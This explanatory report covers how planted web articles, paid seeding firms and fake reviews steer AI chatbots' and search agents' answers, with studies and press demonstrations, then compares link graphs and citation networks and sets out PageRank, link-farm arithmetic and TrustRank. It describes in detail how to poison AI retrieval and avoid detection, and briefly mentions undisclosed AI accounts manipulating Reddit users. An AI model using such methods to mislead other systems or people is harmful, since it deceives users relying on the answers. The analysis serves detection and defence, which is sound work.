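These percentages cover only the period from the day a tool first cited an article. Yuanbao's 100% is based on only five answers from the end of the week.

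A tool can cite a planted article without repeating its claims. Perplexity linked to a planted article in 13 of its 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail, while Doubao repeated planted details in 23 of 35. Repeating a detail doesn't prove that the tool endorsed the claim, since an answer that questioned a made-up figure would also count as repeating it. These are ordinary search tools, which answer in a single step. A research agent might search further and find no independent mention of the protocol, or it might find more of the planted articles.

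### Why the other topics mostly failed

Asking ten tools five questions a day for seven days gives at most 350 answers per topic. About 37% of the answers about the protocol cited an article on it, compared with 9% of those about the keyboard and 5% of those about programmers. None of the four English-web tools cited the keyboard articles, and only Perplexity cited those about programmers.

The failure on the programmer question is mostly unsurprising, because the topic already had plenty of coverage. The keyboard result is harder to explain, because nobody had written about that keyboard before. The researchers asked about it as a shopper would, starting with whether it suited a particular use, then moving to comparisons and a decision. Such questions can bring up reviews of real keyboards, whereas searching for what the protocol is turns up little but the planted articles. This explanation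 is a guess, since the topics differed in several ways at once.

A follow-up suggests that planting articles about invented products can work. The researchers made up ten more topics, including a snack shop, a toy, a theme park and a smart doorway latch, and published one article about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Planted content appeared in answers about nine of the ten topics. About 32% of the 2,100 answers cited an article, and 29% contained a planted detail. The one failure was a scented storage box, apparently because the tools misread its name and answered about something else.

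Getting through was an easy test, however, because it required only one citation from any of the ten tools in a week. The keyboard and the programmer question also passed, with three tools each. The latch reached three tools and the toy four, so the keyboard's reach was near the low end of the usual range. DeepSeek cited none of the original articles during the first week and none of the follow-up articles. It spreads its citations over many sites, which may make it less likely to cite any single post. However, ChatGPT's most-cited site accounts for about the same small share of its citations, and ChatGPT did cite the protocol.

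More articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. The researchers invented six more technologies and published between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu. The ten tools together produced 24 citations for the technology with one article and 128 for the one with 20. The articles about each technology covered a different topic and were published at a different time, so topic or timing may explain some of the difference.

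### After the articles disappeared

The researchers kept asking about the original three topics for 15 days and deleted all 27 articles after day 11. Citations then fell but didn't stop. Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the protocol on the last day, and several other tools continued to cite deleted articles at a low rate. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tools relied on cached copies or on search indexes that had not yet been updated.

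The test therefore shows that a planted claim can persist for at least four days after its source is gone. It might last longer, but the test can't show how much longer because the daily questions ended then. This delay matters for any response that relies on removing posts. If a moderator deleted Tarnwell's fake customer review, the homeowner's agent might still receive its text for a while, and she would find a dead link if she tried to check it.

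### What $14 bought

The Fudan team also hired a seeding firm. Posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication, they paid $14 to promote an imaging technique they had made up. The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44 the firm had delivered 13 public posts on five Chinese platforms, and at 19:44 Doubao cited one of them and repeated planted details. None of the ten tools had produced those details before the purchase.

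The posts came from accounts that had previously written about unrelated industries, which suggests that the firm keeps a stock of accounts for many clients. The researchers asked for the posts to be taken down but couldn't ensure that they were, because they didn't control the accounts.

This is unusually good evidence that a seeding firm can deliver what it sells, because the researchers observed every step from payment to answer. But it covers only one purchase, one topic and one confirmed tool. The imaging technique was also a topic in a data void, so the purchase doesn't show that the same firm could have pushed Tarnwell's filter past well-reviewed competitors.

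### The Apollo-9 wristband

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had aired a similar demonstration on 15 March 2026, when part of its annual consumer rights gala covered the manipulation of AI answers. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and used it to promote the Apollo-9, a nonexistent fitness wristband whose supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider staged this for CCTV's reporters, so the Apollo-9 was a test rather than a scam they had uncovered (China Media Project, 2026).

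*315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (陈, 2026), a report for the 21st Century Business Herald, describes two tests. In the first, the program published two articles, and two hours later the insider asked one chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name. The chatbot repeated the invented features. In the second, the program published 11 more articles over three days, made up of eight "expert" reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. The insider then asked for a health wristband recommendation without naming a product, and two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

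Some English accounts do not distinguish between these two results. China Daily, for example, reports that two models recommended the wristband within hours. The second result is much more surprising, because a model answering an open question about wristbands has thousands of genuine pages to draw on, whereas a question that names an invented product leads almost inevitably to the planted pages.

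It is also harder to interpret. The broadcast didn't name the two chatbots, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* points out, so nobody can repeat the test on the same systems. We also don't know how many chatbots the insider tried or how often he asked. Two recommendations would be alarming if he tried only two chatbots, but much less so if he asked ten chatbots ten times each. The World Journal article *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* quotes Doubao and Qwen as replying that the poisoning had not affected them. These replies appear to be the chatbots' own output rather than statements from their makers, and a chatbot's output is very weak evidence of whether it has been poisoned.

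星岛头条's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline, reports that a journalist from The Paper, a Shanghai news site, bought this kind of promotion that same month. The journalist paid 100 yuan, about $14, to promote an invented cosmetic surgery clinic. Half a day later, a major AI platform listed it first among reliable clinics in one district of Wuxi and described it as a local business founded in 2004, with full surgical qualifications. In a second test, an invented maker of heart supplements ranked above well-known brands less than four hours after payment.

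The clinic is a more worrying case than the wristband because someone might have gone there for surgery. Clinics in a single district may also be an easier target than a whole product category, since few pages compare them and a handful of new pages can have a large effect. Again, the published account doesn't name the platform or give a success rate.

### One page can be enough

Planted claims can mislead AI systems even without a coordinated campaign. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a championship he had made up. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Nobody else had ranked reporters this way, so his page alone could supply the whole answer.

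In an earlier test, in 2024, the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues invented an eye disease called bixonimania and described it in two fake preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. ThePrint reports that the papers included thanks to Starfleet Academy and that one contained a statement that it was entirely made up. Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot described the disease as intriguing and rare, Google's Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, and Perplexity gave a figure for how common it was. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some scientists also cited the papers, presumably without reading them.

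False claims can also spread across several sites without anyone planning it. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for news about her field and being told about a September 2025 Google update that never took place. Perplexity cited two marketing agencies' blogs. Ray's theory is that the story began in an AI-written article and was copied by other sites that generate their articles automatically, but she has no proof of this.

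To an agent, these blogs would look much like Tarnwell's, and an investigator who found them might easily suspect a campaign.

### Peptide sellers on a biohacking forum

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), the moderators said that companies selling these products, some of which are grey-market compounds, had been covertly posting there so that AI chatbots would pick up their claims. Nobody has measured whether the companies succeeded.

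The moderators are a good source on the spam because they see the accounts and posting patterns, but they can't see what chatbots do with it. The supplement simulation by Zhang and colleagues makes it plausible that some of the sellers' posts had an effect, though it didn't test the live forum.

Measuring the real effect would be difficult even with access to the chatbots. Peptides are real products that many people write about sincerely, so a chatbot's praise for one may come from a seller's post, from an enthusiast or from what the model learned in training. The Fudan researchers could trace their influence only because they had planted details that appeared nowhere else.

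### Does the Pravda network shape chatbot answers?

The same difficulty underlies a dispute about the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published millions of articles in 2024 but attracted few human readers, so some researchers concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network had infected Western AI tools.

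Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The chatbots referred to these sites mainly when answering narrow questions that more reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that these data voids explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

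Some of the gap between a third and 5% comes from the questions. NewsGuard selected claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it can't measure how often ordinary users would encounter the propaganda.

It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot's answer came from the network. The network mostly copies from other sources, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found the claim in Russian state media. Only a citation links the answer to the network, and even then the chatbot might have given the same answer without the network's content.

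The two explanations are partly compatible. A network that publishes on every subject in dozens of languages will fill many data voids, whether or not its operators look for them. Guerra and colleagues showed that a single page in a data void can reach commercial chatbots. So the network probably has some influence on chatbots' answers to obscure questions, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that it shapes what they say about the war in Ukraine or other heavily reported subjects.

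### The market for seeding

Companies sell these services openly. China Media Project reports prices on Chinese shopping sites of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months of service. One firm told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a place in the top three on any AI platform. Another, in Jiangsu, told The Paper that it signed 20 to 30 brands a day.

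Nobody has independently confirmed these figures, and the firms have an incentive to exaggerate. Estimates of the whole market are no more reliable. The research company iiMedia puts Chinese spending on generative engine optimization in 2025 at 34.9 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. Its competitor Analysys puts it at about 250 million yuan, according to MGR Online's *แฉขบวนการ ‘วางยา AI’ ในจีน! ใช้รีวิวปลอมปั่นแบรนด์กำมะลอติดอันดับแชตบอต* (2026). The first estimate is about 140 times the second, so the companies are presumably counting different things. Both also include honest optimization, so neither shows how much is spent on seeding.

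Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers, eight in China and five serving English-speaking markets. Nearly all offered to write content or monitor AI answers. Far fewer advertised posting on several platforms. The paper's text puts the number at three, but its table marks six, all of them Chinese. The case of the peptide sellers suggests that English-language seeding may not be rare, and the companies that do it may not advertise it.

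The industry's own test of success is weak. In the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an industry association official says firms typically prove their work by asking a chatbot the same question before and after a campaign and showing that only the later answer mentions the client. But chatbot answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a firm that keeps asking may eventually get a mention without having done anything. A fairer test would repeat the same questions many times before and after the campaign, and would include similar brands that hadn't bought one.

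The firms also offer to deal with bad reviews. One told 陈 that it could bury complaints about slow service under new positive articles or, with the client's permission, get the original posts deleted by reporting them to the platform. The same firm stressed that everything it published was true. Experiments with planted pages suggest that honest evidence often protects an agent, so removing it could do as much harm as adding false praise, though no test has measured this.

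The CCTV broadcast doesn't seem to have hurt business. By June, the Beijing newspaper found that firms that used to promise models would recommend a product now talked about "source management" and helping models understand a brand correctly. More people had also heard of the service.

### What forums and encyclopedias can do

Banning a topic, as r/biohackers did, keeps out new posts by sellers, but it also keeps out posts by people who want to warn others about a bad product. Old posts may stay in search results, and a seller can move to another forum.

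Forum members can also be slow to recognise undisclosed AI accounts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 such accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the experiment's comments, reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 and adapted their arguments to what they could infer about each user. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them after it had ended. The experiment aimed to persuade people, not AI agents, but a seeding campaign could use the same kind of account. Such a campaign might be even harder to spot, because mentioning a product takes only a few ordinary comments.

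Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, and anyone running an automated editing program needs approval first. These rules give volunteers clear grounds for removing undisclosed advertising. But enforcement depends on someone noticing the problem, and the Zhemao hoaxes lasted ten years on Chinese Wikipedia.

The AI companies could act without waiting for the forums. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the operators of all ten tools. Six operators acknowledged the report and indicated that they would take it into account.

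### Fines for seeding firms

Chinese regulators have begun to punish seeding firms. *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*, a report on the technology news site ITHome (IT之家), describes two cases from 2026. In Shenzhen, a small firm had studied what AI models tend to cite, made up industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The city's market regulator fined it 50,000 yuan for false advertising. Earlier, in June, a district regulator in Beijing had imposed the same fine on a firm that published invented figures about itself on its own website, including a 49% market share.

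The fine is about $7,200, one and a half times the price of the most expensive three-month subscription on the shopping sites. It would be a very small expense for a firm with 200 clients.

The Shenzhen regulator punished the false advertising itself, while the Beijing regulator also found that the firm had interfered with the normal operation of AI search products. False advertising is much easier to prove. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), by two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argues that a made-up ranking can be illegal even if no AI system ever cites it and no customer believes it. Proving interference requires evidence of how the firm affected the system, and one bad answer isn't enough because the next attempt might produce a good one. The paper suggests combining repeated tests over time with the firm's records of what it posted and where.

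Their hardest case is a campaign without a clear lie. A company could commission many articles that each make a true statement about its product, but choose the statements to mislead as a whole. Current law offers no simple way to judge the articles together or to prove that they caused the AI's recommendation.

A lawyer interviewed in *大模型被“投毒”之后，AI时代需要寻找责任的“锚点* (董, 2026), another report for the 21st Century Business Herald, holds the client primarily responsible because it pays for the false claim and profits from it. He says the seeding firm may share the liability. In his view, an AI company would usually escape liability if it picked up false pages unknowingly and removed them after a complaint, but it might be liable if it ignored an obvious warning, such as a sudden flood of pages about a nonexistent product. This would give AI companies a reason to look for such floods, although a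 campaign as small as the Fudan purchase, with 13 posts, may not stand out.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling fake consumer reviews since October 2024. The rule would presumably cover the post by Tarnwell's fake customer even if only AI agents read it. But the commission would first have to connect the account to Tarnwell, and an AI answer that cites the post does not help identify who wrote it.

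## How web links differ from scholarly citations

Anyone who wants to hold Tarnwell responsible for its fake reviews has to show that the forum post, the review and the two blogs come from one company. The links between them are an obvious place to look. Search engines have judged web pages by their links since the late 1990s, and researchers had judged journals by their references for decades before that. Both groups also had to learn to spot people who inflate link or citation counts.

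In a link graph, the nodes are web pages or whole sites, and a directed edge runs from each node to every node it links to. In a citation network, the nodes are scholarly works, and a directed edge runs from each work to every work in its reference list. A program written to analyze one kind of network will usually run on the other, but the same pattern can be suspicious in one and ordinary in the other.

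### References point backwards

A paper can normally cite only work that already exists, so references lead back in time and a citation network has almost no cycles. Web pages can be edited after they are published, so the owner of a ten-year-old page can add a link to a new page, and the new page can link back.

Citation data contain few cycles. *Order in Innovation* (Ho, Price and colleagues, 2023) traced the papers, patents and clinical trials behind eight vaccines and found that 0.07% of the citations lay on a cycle. Some of these cycles arose because authors cited each other's manuscripts before publication, and others came from labelling errors. *Social Network Analysis* (2018), which maps the literature on that subject, found 41 groups of works that cite each other in cycles. Most of these works appeared in the same journal issue as others in their group, including 12 papers from one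 special issue.

Stanford's library of network data, SNAP, includes *cit Patents*, a dataset of 3.77 million US patents. It has no cycles, meaning that no chain of citations leads back to the patent where it started. Batagelj writes in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* that large cycles usually indicate an error in the data. He makes an exception for high-energy physics papers on the preprint server arXiv, where the data merge all versions of a paper, so a revised paper can cite work that cited the original. In one such SNAP collection of 27,770 papers, 27% are all connected to each other in both directions by chains of references.

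A loop of scholarly citations is a useful warning sign because it is rare and an investigator can check for innocent causes, such as a special issue. Web pages link in loops so often that a loop between them is almost useless as a warning. In SNAP's *Stanford web graph*, which covers the university's own pages in 2002, 53% of the pages can all reach each other by following links.

The warning sign also disappears when she adds up citations by journal, because journals keep publishing and can cite each other. *The large-scale structure of journal citation networks* (2011) found that 6,708 journals, the large majority of those it examined, form a single group in which a reader can get from any journal to any other by following references.

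### The bow tie

Broder, Kumar and colleagues published the best-known map of the web's structure in *Graph structure in the web* (2000), which analysed about 200 million pages that the search engine AltaVista had collected in May 1999. They found a core of pages that can all reach each other by following links. Links lead to the core from a group of pages they called IN, and from the core to another group called OUT, but no links lead back in either case. Drawn side by side, the three groups look like a bow tie. Most other pages are in "tendrils" that connect to IN or OUT but bypass the core, and the rest are disconnected.

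*The Graph Structure in the Web* (Meusel, Vigna and colleagues, 2015) repeated the analysis on 3.5 billion pages from a 2012 crawl by Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes copies of large parts of the web.

| Part of the web | 1999 crawl | 2012 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 27.7% | 51.3% |
| IN | 21.3% | 32.0% |
| OUT | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| Tendrils | 21.5% | 4.9% |
| Disconnected | 8.2% | 5.8% |
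| Page pairs with a path from one to the other | 24% | 48% |

The web had become denser, with an average of 36.8 links per page, up from 7.5. But Meusel and colleagues attribute the changed proportions mostly to how the two crawlers chose their pages. *Decoding the structure of the WWW* compared four other crawls and also concluded that the observed structure depends strongly on the crawler.

Citation networks have a very different structure from the web. *Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks* (Shi, Tseng and Adamic, 2009) examined two digital libraries, ACM and CiteSeer. In each, about 96% of the papers were connected when references could be followed in either direction. When references could be followed only from the citing paper to the cited one, a path existed for 0.65% of pairs in ACM and 0.41% in CiteSeer, and neither library had a core of significant size.

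On the web, a chain of links from Tarnwell's blog to its shop would be weak evidence of a connection, since nearly half of all page pairs in the 2012 crawl had such a chain. The blog's place in the bow tie wouldn't distinguish it from honest sites. A new blog that links to Wikipedia but has no incoming links belongs to IN, along with almost a third of the pages in that crawl, many of them presumably from honest sites that nobody had linked to yet.

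### Papers stay and pages change

Shi and colleagues note that a citation network only grows, because new papers add nodes and references but none disappear. If two authors traded citations in 2010, those citations are still in their reference lists. But a website owner can add a link for a week and then remove it, and an investigator with one crawl sees only the links that existed on the day the crawler visited. Detecting a temporary campaign requires several crawls, frequent enough that at least one runs while the links are up.

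Web pages also change more than papers do after others refer to them. A cited paper's text mostly stays the same, but a web page keeps its incoming links when someone edits it, so the new text has a reputation based on the old text. An edit to a popular forum thread, like those Zhang and colleagues simulated, creates no new page and need not add a link, so it can leave any score calculated from links alone unchanged.

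Scholarly papers also have publication dates, so an investigator can compare a paper's citations with those of other papers from the same year and judge whether a sudden rise is unusual. Web pages often show no date or only the date of the last edit, which makes it harder to estimate how many links a page should have for its age.

### Who can add a node

A paper takes weeks or months of work and can be rejected by a journal's editors and reviewers, while a web page takes minutes. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University found that most of the platforms they tried hardly delay a new post. Tarnwell can generate a hundred pages that link to its shop in an afternoon, but producing a hundred papers that cite a study would take much more work.

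The difference between web links and scholarly citations is one of degree. Preprint servers check papers only lightly, which is how the fake papers on bixonimania got through. The people who compile citation data also do much of the filtering. In *StatCite*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a network of 189,101 papers from 62 journals in statistics and related fields, removing comments and editorials and leaving out references to anything outside their collection. This makes the network cleaner, but it would not show a cluster of dubious papers in a journal outside those 62.

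Link graphs also have gaps. Meusel and colleagues estimate that their crawl included at least one page from 18% of the domains registered at the time. Many of the other domains had no real website. A crawl like this could easily have missed Tarnwell's new review site even though a search engine had indexed it.

Authorship is also easier to establish for papers, which list names and usually employers. Even so, Deng and colleagues didn't map co-authorship, because different people share a name and one person's name can appear in several forms. On the web, an investigator often has only a username or a domain, and neither reliably corresponds to one person. Reddit's domain holds the work of millions of people, and a single company can own many domains. Meusel and colleagues found a group of job-search sites, with a separate domain for each city, that all linked to each other.

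### What a link means

Those job sites show why mutual links are hard to interpret. Every site linked to all the others, which is what a spammer might arrange to make a group of sites look popular. Among the 200 million pages in the 1999 crawl, a single spammer's group of interlinked pages produced a visible bump in the graph of how many links pages receive. But an honest company with branches in 50 cities can produce the same pattern. Two papers seldom cite each other, so a pair that does deserves more attention than two websites that exchange links.

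People also link for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. The website miibeian.gov.cn ranked 13th among 101 million hosts by PageRank, a score based on incoming links, because every Chinese site had to link to it. It ranked 6,146th by another measure, which depends on how few clicks separate a site from the rest of the web. Menus, advertisements and footers add many more links that nobody chose individually. Meusel and colleagues suggest that publishing software, which tends to produce densely linked sites, may explain why the average number of links per page rose nearly fivefold.

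Citations are more deliberate than web links, but their meaning also varies. An author may cite a paper to build on it, to criticise it or to please a reviewer, and Shi and colleagues point out that some authors haven't read what they cite. A citation network usually records all of these as the same kind of edge. Still, someone had a reason to include each reference, so an odd concentration of references needs explaining in a way that an odd concentration of footer links doesn't.

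### PageRank

Larry Page, Sergey Brin and colleagues at Stanford introduced PageRank in 1998, and it became the basis of Google's search engine. It scores a page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Imagine someone who moves around the web at random. At each step she follows a link on the current page with probability d and jumps to a random page with probability 1 − d. A page's PageRank is the share of her time that she spends there:

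PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page j that links to page i, and L(j) is the number of links on page j. A page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. On a page with no links, the surfer always jumps. The probability d is called the damping factor, and *PageRank for ranking authors in co-citation networks* (2010) gives Google's value as 0.85.

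The idea behind PageRank came from research on journals. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin proposed measuring a journal's influence by the influence of the journals that cite it. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) shows that one of their measures is equivalent to PageRank without damping. *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013) reports that Page's patent application cites their work, along with the 1972 article in which Garfield introduced the journal impact factor to a wide scientific audience. But Page and his colleagues rejected simple counts of incoming links because the web has features that academic databases lack.

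A web of four pages shows how cycles affect PageRank. A buying guide links to a laboratory's report and to Tarnwell's product page. The report links back to the guide, and Tarnwell's product page and blog link to each other.

Now suppose the four pages are papers instead, with the guide the newest and the blog the oldest. The laboratory report can no longer cite the guide, and the blog can no longer cite the product page, because a paper can't cite one written after it. The other three links stay. The table gives the PageRank of each paper with d = 0.85.

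| Page or paper | Web pages, with cycles | Papers, without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Buying guide | 10.9% | 16.5% |
| Laboratory report | 8.4% | 23.5% |
| Tarnwell's product page | 41.6% | 23.5% |
| Tarnwell's blog | 39.1% | 36.5% |

On the web, Tarnwell's two pages hold 81% of the total score. A surfer who reaches either page can only go back and forth between them until she happens to jump. The guide links to the laboratory and to Tarnwell equally, but Tarnwell's product page gets five times the laboratory's score. If Tarnwell removed the link from its blog back to the product page, the product page and the laboratory would tie at 21.8%.

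Among papers, the laboratory and Tarnwell have equal scores, and rank passes back through citations to the oldest work. Tarnwell can't create the loop because the old paper's reference list is fixed. It could still raise its score by writing new papers that cite the product paper, but this would take much more work than adding a link.

In a larger network, the loop's effect depends on d. When rank reaches the product page from outside, a fraction d of it goes to the blog and d² returns to the product page, then d⁴ after the next round trip, and so on. In total, the product page receives 1/(1 − d²) times the original amount, which is 3.6 times with d = 0.85 but only 1.3 times with d = 0.5. Link farms, sets of pages created to raise another page's rank, exploit the same effect on a larger scale.

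Researchers who apply PageRank to citations tend to use a damping factor of 0.5. *Finding Scientific Gems with Google*, which ranked *Physical Review* articles, explains this choice by suggesting that scientists typically follow references for about two steps, whereas web surfers go further. *Promise and Pitfalls of Extending Google's PageRank Algorithm to Citation Networks* (2009) adds that age affects papers much more than web pages, because papers can cite only earlier work. An old paper may therefore have a high PageRank partly because it has had more time to collect citations, so an investigator looking for suspiciously high scores has to compare papers of similar age.

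Damping, which adds random jumps, matters more for papers than it did for Pinski and Narin's journals. Without it, someone who followed references from paper to paper would eventually get stuck at a work with no references in the data, and such works would end up with all the rank. This doesn't happen with journals, because they cite each other in cycles.

### Co-citation and bibliographic coupling

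Two works can be related even if neither cites the other. Co-citation counts the later works that cite both. Bibliographic coupling counts the references the two works share. In the four-page web, the guide links to both the laboratory report and Tarnwell's product page, so the report and the product page have a co-citation count of one. The guide and Tarnwell's blog both link to the product page, so they have a coupling count of one.

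Deng and colleagues define both with a matrix A, in which A(i, j) is 1 if work i cites work j and 0 otherwise:

co-citation of i and j = Σ A(k, i) × A(k, j)

coupling of i and j = Σ A(i, k) × A(j, k)

Each sum runs over every work k in the network. In matrix notation, these are the entries of AᵀA and AAᵀ.

Coupling comes from the two works' own reference lists, so their authors control it, and it doesn't change after publication. Co-citation depends on later authors and can keep growing for decades. To fake a high co-citation count, someone has to write or influence the citing papers, as members of a citation cartel do when they agree to cite each other. On the web, one person with enough pages can produce either pattern.

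Neither count means much without a comparison. The StatCite network has about one million citations but 42 million pairs of papers with a reference in common, or roughly one in 200 of the possible pairs among papers that share a reference with at least one other. Papers on the same method tend to cite the same classic articles. An investigator therefore needs a null model, an estimate of how many shared references to expect when nobody is cheating.

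Bibliographic coupling could expose Tarnwell if its forum post, review and blogs all linked to the same obscure page, such as a fake test certificate. But if none of the four pages contains a link and no other page links to them, there are no links to count.

### Claims and the pages that state them

Tarnwell has little reason to add links, because a research agent can find several pages that agree through separate searches, and search snippets normally leave out a page's links. Real customers often write about their experience without linking to anything, so a post with no links doesn't look odd.

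Leaving out links may lower an attacker's success rate, since linked pages succeeded more often than unlinked ones in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. But the unlinked pages often worked too, and an attacker who worries about detection might accept the lower rate.

What the four Tarnwell pages share is a claim. To record that, an investigator can draw a network with two kinds of node, claims and pages, and connect a page to each claim it makes. The arithmetic is the same as for bibliographic coupling, with claims in place of references. If M(p, c) is 1 when page p states claim c and 0 otherwise, then

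claims shared by pages p and q = Σ M(p, c) × M(q, c)

where the sum covers every claim c. The link graph shows Tarnwell's pages as four unconnected nodes. In the claim-to-page network, all six pairs share a claim.

This network can also connect pages that recommend different products. In the agenda-seeding experiment by Luo and colleagues, the bait page, the laboratory report and the technical explainer all discussed the same invented metric. If the network includes the claim that this metric matters, that claim connects to all three pages and probably to hardly any others.

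Nearly every page about lead filters mentions that lead is harmful, so that claim connects thousands of unrelated pages. Rare details, such as a made-up figure, are better evidence of coordination, just as shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared truths. Tarnwell would want to avoid such details, and could do so by having each page praise the filter in general terms.

It is hard to decide when two pages make the same claim. A program that requires nearly identical wording will miss paraphrases, while a looser one may treat "reduces lead" and "removes all lead" as the same claim, although one could be true and the other false. Claim data are also harder to get than link data. Anyone can rebuild a link graph from Common Crawl's files because each page's code marks its links, but someone has to extract the claims from the text. An agent could extract claims from the pages it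 reads during a run, though it would see only a small part of the network.

Even a complete and accurate network wouldn't show whether the pages agree because one party wrote them all. If ten customers independently report that a filter leaks, their posts form 45 pairs that share a claim, compared with six for Tarnwell's campaign, so the honest group looks more tightly connected. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs information that the network leaves out, such as when each page appeared, which account posted it and what else that account has written.

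## What link-spam detection can and cannot find

Spammers tried an early version of Tarnwell's campaign on search engines around the turn of the century, when they began to generate thousands of pages that all linked to one shop. Researchers responded with methods to find such groups of pages in the link graph. What the spammers gained from those links helps explain which planted pages these methods could catch.

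### What a link farm gains

PageRank gives every page a small amount of rank even if no other page links to it, and a link farm gathers those small amounts on one page. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out the most effective way to do this.

Their farm has one target, the page the spammer wants to promote, and k boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. N is again the number of pages on the web, and c is the damping factor, called d in the earlier PageRank formula. If nobody outside links to the farm, the rank p of the target and the rank b of each boosting page are

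p = (1 − c)/N + c × k × b

b = (1 − c)/N + c × p/k

The first term in each line is what every page gets from random jumps. The target also receives a fraction c of each boosting page's rank, and it passes a fraction c of its own rank back, divided among the k pages. Substituting the second line into the first gives p = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c²p, and therefore

p = (ck + 1)(1 − c) / ((1 − c²)N)

With 100 boosting pages and c = 0.85, the target's rank is about 46.5/N. A page with no incoming links has a rank of 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's rank by about 310. The table gives the target's rank in units of 1/N.

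| Boosting pages | Target doesn't link back | Target links back |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 46.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,275 | 4,595 |

Linking back multiplies the target's rank by 3.6, the same factor as in the loop between Tarnwell's product page and its blog. The farm creates no rank overall. Its 101 pages have a total rank of 101/N, their proportional share of the web's rank, but 46% of that ends up on the target. Links between boosting pages, or from the farm to other sites, would send rank away from the target, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that the best farms have neither kind of link.

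Two spammers can raise both their targets' scores by linking the targets to each other instead of back to the boosting pages. If each spammer has 100 boosting pages, each target's score rises from 46.5/N to 86/N.

A single link from outside can raise the target's rank more than the whole farm does. Suppose a popular forum thread has a rank of 1,000/N and contains 20 links, one of which Tarnwell posted. That link carries a twentieth of the thread's rank, λ = 50/N, and adds cλ/(1 − c²), or about 153/N, to the target's rank. Tarnwell would need 333 more boosting pages to get the same increase. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call these links hijacked and give unmoderated bulletin boards as one source. Spammers therefore had a good reason to post on other people's sites long before AI systems read those sites.

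### Looking for the shape of a farm

Programs generate most large spam farms, which tend to be very regular. One way to find them is to count how many pages have each number of incoming or outgoing links. These counts normally follow a smooth curve. In earlier work that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina summarise, the vast majority of pages that stood out from the curve belonged to large spam farms.

Another method compares a group's total rank with the rank it receives from outside. The two allied targets have a combined rank of 172/N but receive only 25.5/N from their boosting pages, so they amplify what they receive almost seven times. The highest possible factor is roughly 1/(1 − c), or 6.7, and a group close to that limit probably has its links arranged to keep rank inside. This isn't always spam, because bloggers who often link to each other can produce the same pattern.

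Spammers can also avoid regular link structures with little loss of rank. An alliance of four link farms can connect its targets in 1,606 ways that all give the same maximum combined rank.

The linked pages that Ye and colleagues planted in their TRACE experiment resemble a small link farm, with one entry page and six supporting pages. Under the formula, six boosting pages would give the entry page a rank of at most 3.3/N. That rank is too low to help the page much in search results, and the group is too small to stand out among honest ones, such as the rings of linked sites that hobbyists have made since the early web.

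Link-spam detection would be more useful against a seller with thousands of domains. Such a seller might use a link farm to raise its pages in the results for a competitive search such as "best lead filter", where a new site would otherwise never appear. Without the farm's advantage, the seller would be limited to data voids, which are searches with few relevant results, and to planting claims on other people's pages.

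### Trust that starts from vetted sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, propose a method that doesn't depend on the farm's shape. They assume that good pages seldom link to bad ones, since people who write useful pages have little reason to recommend spam. If an expert confirms that a few sites are good, the sites they link to are probably good too. The sites those link to are also probably good, but this is less certain.

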